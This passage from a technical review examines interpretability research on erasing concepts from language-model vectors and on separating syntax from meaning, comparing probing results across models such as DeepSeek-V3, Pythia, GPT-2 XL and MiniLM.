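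*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports the same weakness in stronger methods. Nonlinear classifiers could still recover removed attributes after earlier linear and nonlinear methods, including adversarial training that adjusts the whole language model. The paper's own method lowers a measure of statistical dependence in small steps, so the researchers can track how much usefulness the vector loses at each step.

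### When syntax and meaning overlap

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a model with a structure like ParaBART's. An encoder turns a language model's vector into a new vector *z*, and a decoder rebuilds the original from *z* and the value of the property to be removed. Because the decoder gets that value separately, *z* doesn't need to encode it. The loss replaces ParaBART's adversary with a penalty that is zero only if *z* and the property are statistically independent.

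They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and *z* is independent of the property, then *z* has lost only that property. Actual training only approaches these conditions. With BERT vectors of short biographies, a new classifier could predict a person's gender with only about 56% accuracy, close to chance, while another could still predict which of 28 professions the person had with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of removal, the method of Akbari and colleagues kept profession accuracy at 56% to 61%.

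The proof also assumes that the property is independent of the information worth keeping. Simai and colleagues note that if the two are entangled, no method can remove the property completely and keep all of that information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also finds that perfect removal is not always possible, and derives an upper limit on how much information can remain when it is.

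Syntax and meaning are entangled. "She left." and "Did she leave?" have different top constituents, and one is a statement while the other is a question. The class "VP ." consists largely of commands. An embedding that kept all of a sentence's meaning would let a probe tell these classes apart, so the ideal top-constituents score for ParaBART is well above 5%, though nobody has worked out what it is.

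One way around this is to ask whether the embedding reveals more about a sentence's syntax than the sentence's meaning does. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make this distinction for image embeddings. In their chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. After they used LEACE to remove information about the tube from the embeddings, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. They also prove that whenever the diagnosis and the tube are associated, no embedding can keep a linear signal of the diagnosis while hiding the tube from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis.

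The equivalent test for ParaBART would compare sentences with the same meaning, for instance by checking whether a probe can identify which of several paraphrases an embedding came from. The evaluation on Quora pairs comes closest, but it measures the distance between two paraphrases, not whether a probe can recover their structure.

### Two opposite measures of success

Huang and colleagues count a lower top-constituents score as success, whereas Wieting and colleagues were satisfied when the semantic vector of the Bilingual Generative Transformer scored higher than the language vector. These views differ because the training data differ. ParaBART trains on paraphrases, which vary in syntax while the meaning stays the same, and the Bilingual Generative Transformer trains on translations, which often keep the main structure of the original.

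The two semantic vectors nevertheless scored similarly. ParaBART reached 67.2% on top constituents against 70.5% for the Bilingual Generative Transformer, and 33.9% against 29.7% on tree depth, though the probes may have differed. On the four STS years for which both papers used the same datasets, the correlations average 76.4 for ParaBART and 75.9 for the Bilingual Generative Transformer. The Bilingual Generative Transformer, which was free to keep syntax in its semantic vector, therefore matched human judgements of similarity almost as well as ParaBART, which was trained to remove it.

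## Separating syntax from meaning inside large language models

VGVAE, the Bilingual Generative Transformer and ParaBART separate meaning from syntax because they are trained to. An ordinary language model is trained only to predict text, but its vectors might still keep the two partly separate. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) looked for this separation mainly in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They repeated the experiments on Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, and used training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9b to see when during training the separation appears.

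### Averaging sentences that share a structure or a meaning

If several sentences share a structure but have unrelated meanings, the average of their vectors should keep what they have in common, while the differences in meaning largely cancel out. Acevedo and colleagues call this average a syntactic centroid. The average over several translations of one sentence is its semantic centroid.

They define structure as a sequence of parts of speech, or template. "We must carefully observe the rules" consists of a pronoun, a modal verb, an adverb, a verb, a determiner and a plural noun, and so does "We can barely see the stars". Language models wrote the data: 2,098 English statements of 6 to 10 words, in 96 templates with at least five sentences each. Each sentence also has

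- a "syntax twin", with the same template and an unrelated meaning;
- an English paraphrase with a different structure, such as "The rules must be followed with care";
- translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

To remove the syntax from a sentence vector *X*, the researchers subtract its component along the syntactic centroid *S*:

*X* − (*X*·*S* / |*S*|²) *S*.

Suppose *X* is (3, 4), and two other sentences with the same template have the vectors (3, 1) and (1, −1).

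1. The average of the two is *S* = (2, 0).
2. *X*·*S* is 6 and |*S*|² is 4, so the component of *X* along *S* is 1.5 times (2, 0), or (3, 0).
3. Subtracting it leaves (0, 4).

The removed part accounts for 9 of the 25 units of squared length, or 36%. The same method removes meaning by using the semantic centroid, which excludes the English sentence and its paraphrase. It removes a different direction for each template or meaning, whereas amnesic probing removes the same directions from every vector.

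Each sentence has one vector per token, so the researchers either concatenated or averaged the vectors of the last few tokens, using six tokens for the syntax experiments and three for the semantic ones. The average is closer to an ordinary sentence embedding, although it leaves out the earlier tokens.

### Which layers carry syntax and which carry meaning

To compare two sets of sentences, such as the originals and their twins, Acevedo and colleagues take an original and find its nearest neighbour among the other originals. They then find where the neighbour's twin ranks among all the other twins by closeness to the first sentence's twin. Among 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 200 gives a similarity of 0.8. Similarity is close to 1 if the nearest neighbours always match, and 0 if the ranks are random. The score measures whether the two sets are arranged alike, so it can be high even if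 sentences are far from their own twins.

In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between originals and twins stayed above 0.7 in every layer when the vectors were joined and above 0.4 when they were averaged. Averaging discards token order, which matters for syntax. The similarity between originals and paraphrases was instead low in the early layers, highest in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Averaging raised it, probably because paraphrases express the same content in a different order.

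An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025), also found that the vectors of translated sentences predicted each other best in DeepSeek-V3's central layers, across six language pairs. In Gemma3-12b, however, predictability between paraphrases peaked much earlier and then dipped.

The flat curve for syntax suggests that the method mostly detects parts of speech. A token's vector can indicate that the token is a noun before the model has processed much context, and six such vectors in a row nearly specify a template, though they may not show which words combine into phrases. BERT's top-constituents score, by contrast, rose until the middle layers.

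Removing the matching centroid lowered both kinds of similarity considerably. As a control, the researchers removed the centroid of a different template or sentence, which usually lowered similarity less. But in the middle layers with joined vectors, removing even the wrong syntactic centroid strongly affected the twins. Acevedo and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

### The asymmetry between the two removals

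Removing the semantic centroids from the originals and their twins barely changed syntactic similarity, and removing randomly chosen semantic centroids had a comparable effect. But removing the syntactic centroids from the paraphrase pairs noticeably reduced semantic similarity, especially in the central layers. This drop was larger than the one from removing a random template's centroid and smaller than the one from removing the correct semantic centroid.

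Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that matters for meaning, such as the position of each noun relative to the verb. If so, meaning would depend on syntax more than the reverse.

They also ran two simpler tests. One uses logistic regression to predict which of the 96 templates a sentence has. The other measures how often a sentence's paraphrase is among the three sentences closest to it by cosine similarity. The table gives the best result from any layer, in percent. Each cell lists template accuracy first, then paraphrase retrieval.

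| Removed from the vectors | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 / 85 | 82 / 91 | 86 / 55 |
| Semantic centroid | 85 / 66 | 82 / 66 | 86 / 42 |
| Another sentence's semantic centroid | 85 / 83 | 82 / 88 | 85 / 53 |
| Syntactic centroid | 10 / 90 | 1 / 92 | 1 / 64 |
| Another template's syntactic centroid | 81 / 85 | 79 / 90 | 78 / 54 |

Removing the semantic centroid again did not affect syntax. But removing the syntactic centroid made paraphrases easier to find in all three models, so the asymmetry depends on how one measures meaning. One possible reason, which Acevedo and colleagues did not test, is that the neighbourhood score can pick up structure even in paraphrases. If ChatGPT turned most sentences of one template into similar passives, these sentences would be neighbours both before and after paraphrasing. Removing syntax would then lower the score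 with no loss of meaning.

The fall in template accuracy to 10% or less also overstates how much syntax is gone, because the researchers trained the classifier on the intact vectors of the twins and then applied it to the altered originals. Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with adversaries showed that only a new classifier trained on the altered vectors can reveal what remains. After the removal, a vector's dot product with its own template's centroid is exactly zero, as with (0, 4) and (2, 0) above, so a classifier that knew all 96 centroids could recover the label by looking for the zero.

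### What the centroids leave unexplained

Acevedo and colleagues use figures like the 36% in the worked example to measure how much of a vector the centroids account for. They first subtract the average of all the sentence vectors, so that a component common to every vector doesn't count. They also remove the small overlap between the two centroids, whose average cosine is 0.1.

The syntactic share was larger in the early layers and the semantic share in the central ones. Together they explained at most about 40% of the squared length in the central layers. The centroids may be too crude to explain more, since an average over as few as five sentences still contains some of their individual meanings. Sentence vectors probably also hold a lot of information that is neither syntax nor meaning in this sense.

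A probe can read a property from a small component of a vector, so a component's squared length doesn't measure how much information it carries. Squared length is more useful for comparing stages of training. In Pythia-6.9b, the syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training, while the semantic share grew gradually later.

### Learning separate subspaces

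Averaging gives only one direction per template or meaning. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, instead trained a matrix *Q* that maps a sentence vector *h* to *Qh*. The dimensions of *Qh* are split into three blocks, one for syntax, one for meaning and one for the rest. Training moves a sentence closer to its paraphrase in the meaning block and closer to a sentence with matching structure in the syntax block.

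The study compared three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the dimensions, so it can separate syntax from meaning only if different neurons carry them. An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, and a general invertible matrix can also stretch it. The models were GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Pythia. Each sentence embedding was the average of the token vectors from the penultimate layer. Training used 3,900 paraphrase pairs, plus structural matches that Gemini wrote.

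For the test, Saha and colleagues used 627 other sentences, each with 70 paraphrases and 70 structural matches. One search looks for a single structural match among 70 paraphrases, and another looks for a single paraphrase among 70 structural matches. If the syntactic block finds the structural match 80% of the time and the semantic block finds it 5% of the time, selectivity for syntax is (80 − 5)/80, or about 0.94. Selectivity for meaning swaps the roles of the two blocks and uses the search for the paraphrase. A value of 0 means no separation. The table gives selectivity for syntax, then for meaning, counting a search as successful only if the closest sentence is the correct one.

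| Model | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

The low scores for permutation count against the idea that separate neurons carry syntax and meaning, which Arps and colleagues had suggested after ranking RoBERTa's neurons. The separation appears only in combinations of neurons. In GPT-2 XL it was about equally strong in all layers, whereas the averaging study found meaning concentrated in the middle layers. A trained matrix can amplify a weak signal, while distances between unmodified vectors mostly reflect the largest signal.

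The separation is also uneven. With invertible matrices, the syntactic block still retrieved paraphrases at 20–34% of the semantic block's rate, while the semantic block retrieved structural matches at only 2–6% of the syntactic block's rate. This may be because some paraphrases keep part of the original structure.

Shared words could explain part of the success with syntax. Saha and colleagues report that structural matches seldom have the same token in the same position. But in the examples they print, such as "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Soldiers march through mud on their boots when retreating", every sentence contains "through", "their" and "when". Averaging token vectors preserves much of the information about such words, so the syntactic block could find these matches without representing any structure.

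Retrieval also doesn't show that the models use the two subspaces. Saha and colleagues tested this only in small recurrent networks trained on simple decision tasks. Removing the subspace for judging motion lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and left accuracy on colour at 84%. In the same networks, single directions predicted the motion and colour signals well, but removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Retraining with shuffled labels, in the recurrent networks and in an image model, produced almost no separation, so the method doesn't find subspaces for arbitrary categories. Saha and colleagues did not run this control on the language models.

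### Breaking an embedding model into components

Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, studied three sentence-embedding models, MiniLM, MPNet and a multilingual E5. They first probed the token vectors of 20,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. On MiniLM, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 0.89 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.94. The gap was wider for dependency relation type, and both probes were poor at predicting a token's position in the sentence.

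Random predictions and probes run on shuffled inputs both scored near chance, so the frequency of the labels alone doesn't explain the probes' success. The linear probe may still get much of its 0.89 by recognising words, the problem that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure.

The next step was to represent each token vector as a combination of a few "atoms" from a learned dictionary of 64 or more directions. Training optimised the atoms to rebuild the vector and to predict the token's part of speech and dependency relation. Some atoms specialised, for example in adjectives that modify nouns or in numbers.

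This makes pooling easy to analyse. If token *t* uses atom *d*ₖ with weight *z*ₜₖ, the averaged embedding *s* uses it with the average weight *z̄*ₖ, and the atom contributes *z̄*ₖ(*d*ₖ·*s*). These contributions add up to the squared length of the rebuilt embedding, the same quantity that Acevedo and colleagues divided between syntax and meaning. In MiniLM, nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most and punctuation little. Among the dependency relations, the sentence root, subjects and objects contributed most. This agrees with Nikolaev and Padó's finding that sentence transformers emphasise the participants in the main clause.

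The results for dependency relations are less reliable than those for parts of speech. In the 30 dictionary settings listed for MiniLM, the F1 score for predicting parts of speech reached 0.87, but the score for dependency relations never exceeded 0.44. The contributions also show which kinds of word affect the embedding most, but not whether the embedding records how those words are connected.

### Does closeness predict what a probe can read?

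All of these methods rely to some degree on distances or dot products between vectors. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, argue that such measures are a poor guide to the linguistic information in a vector. For each sentence, they compared the average of the token vectors with the vector of the marker token at the start, then trained linear probes on both, using a benchmark of 216 tasks that includes the SentEval ones. The table gives the probe scores for the average, then for the marker token.

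| Model | Cosine between the two vectors | Top constituents | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Low | 0.398 / 0.391 | 0.200 / 0.181 |
| RoBERTa | High | 0.334 / 0.131 | 0.203 / 0.108 |
| DeBERTa | Near zero | 0.349 / 0.067 | 0.200 / 0.091 |
| Electra | Near zero | 0.365 / 0.307 | 0.209 / 0.196 |

RoBERTa's two vectors are close together but give very different scores, while Electra's are almost perpendicular and give similar scores. All these scores are far below the usual SentEval accuracies, so only comparisons within the table are informative. Word content could barely be recovered from any of the vectors, with a best score of 0.084.

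A training failure may explain some of RoBERTa's difference. Probes of its marker token averaged 0.339 on the benchmark's tests of word forms, most of which have two possible answers. A probe that gives every sentence the same answer scores 0.333 if the measure is F1 averaged over two classes of equal size. The RoBERTa probes in Teo and Nguyen's experiment also seemed to get stuck on one answer.

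The Electra result has stronger support. Nastase and Merlo trained a small network to recognise sentences with the same pattern of noun, prepositional and verb phrases, using 4,004 artificial sentences with 14 patterns. When they trained it on Electra's averages and tested it on the marker tokens, it scored 0.999. The two vectors therefore encode the pattern in the same way despite being almost perpendicular.

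For example, suppose the averages for two sentences are (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), and their marker vectors are (0, 10, 1) and (0, 10, −1). Each sentence's average and marker vectors have a cosine of only 0.01, while the two sentences' averages have a cosine of 0.98. A classifier that uses the third number can separate the sentences using either type of vector.

Acevedo and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem. They scale their vectors to length 1, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by cosine, but they compare distances only within one set of sentences. A large component shared by the whole set, like the 10 above, therefore has little effect on the ranks. For paraphrase retrieval, they first subtract the average of each set. But small components still have little effect on the ranks, so the low similarity of paraphrases in the early layers doesn't show that a probe would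 fail to match them there.

The objection matters less for Saha and colleagues, because their matrix can give more weight to small but useful dimensions. The advantage of invertible matrices over rotations supports Nastase and Merlo's view that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions. The objection matters most for the contributions that Tehenan and colleagues calculated, because an atom that is equally active in every sentence can contribute a lot to the embedding without helping to tell any two sentences apart. Nastase and Merlo tested only BERT-family models that had not been trained for similarity, so it is unknown how strongly the problem affects DeepSeek-V3 or MiniLM.

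### How these methods differ from the three probing tasks

With matched sentences, researchers can change the structure while keeping the meaning the same, and can remove one kind of information and see what happens to the other. The word-content, tree-depth and top-constituent tasks produce three separate scores, which can't show whether the properties share the same directions in the vector. Matched sentences also share only about a tenth of their words on average, which reduces the problem of giveaway words.

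The three tasks also cover things that templates miss. Two sentences can share a template but differ in structure. In "She cut the bread with a knife", the last phrase belongs to the verb, but in "She read the book about the war" it belongs to "the book". By Conneau and colleagues' count, the sentences have tree depths of 6 and 7. Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but found in samples they checked that their templates usually correspond to a single structure. Even so, a centroid exists only for a template already in the data, whereas a tree-depth probe has to detect what very different sentences of depth 9 have in common. Their data also consist of statements, which leaves out the questions and commands that make up several of the top-constituents classes.

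Another difference is that the tree-depth task controls for sentence length, while twins always have the same number of words, so a syntactic centroid can contain information about length as well as structure.

Neither the averaging study nor the subspace study measured word content after separating syntax from meaning. A semantic centroid is computed only from translations, so removing it might leave much of the information about which English words are in the sentence, such as "begin" rather than "start".

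Probing the centroids would combine the two approaches. *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (2021) averaged GPT-2's vectors over sentences with the same syntax. It then used linear models to try to predict part of speech and tree depth from the averages, along with word frequency and features of word meaning that the averages should have lost. Acevedo and colleagues did not probe their centroids, so what they removed as syntax could include length, function words and phrase structure.
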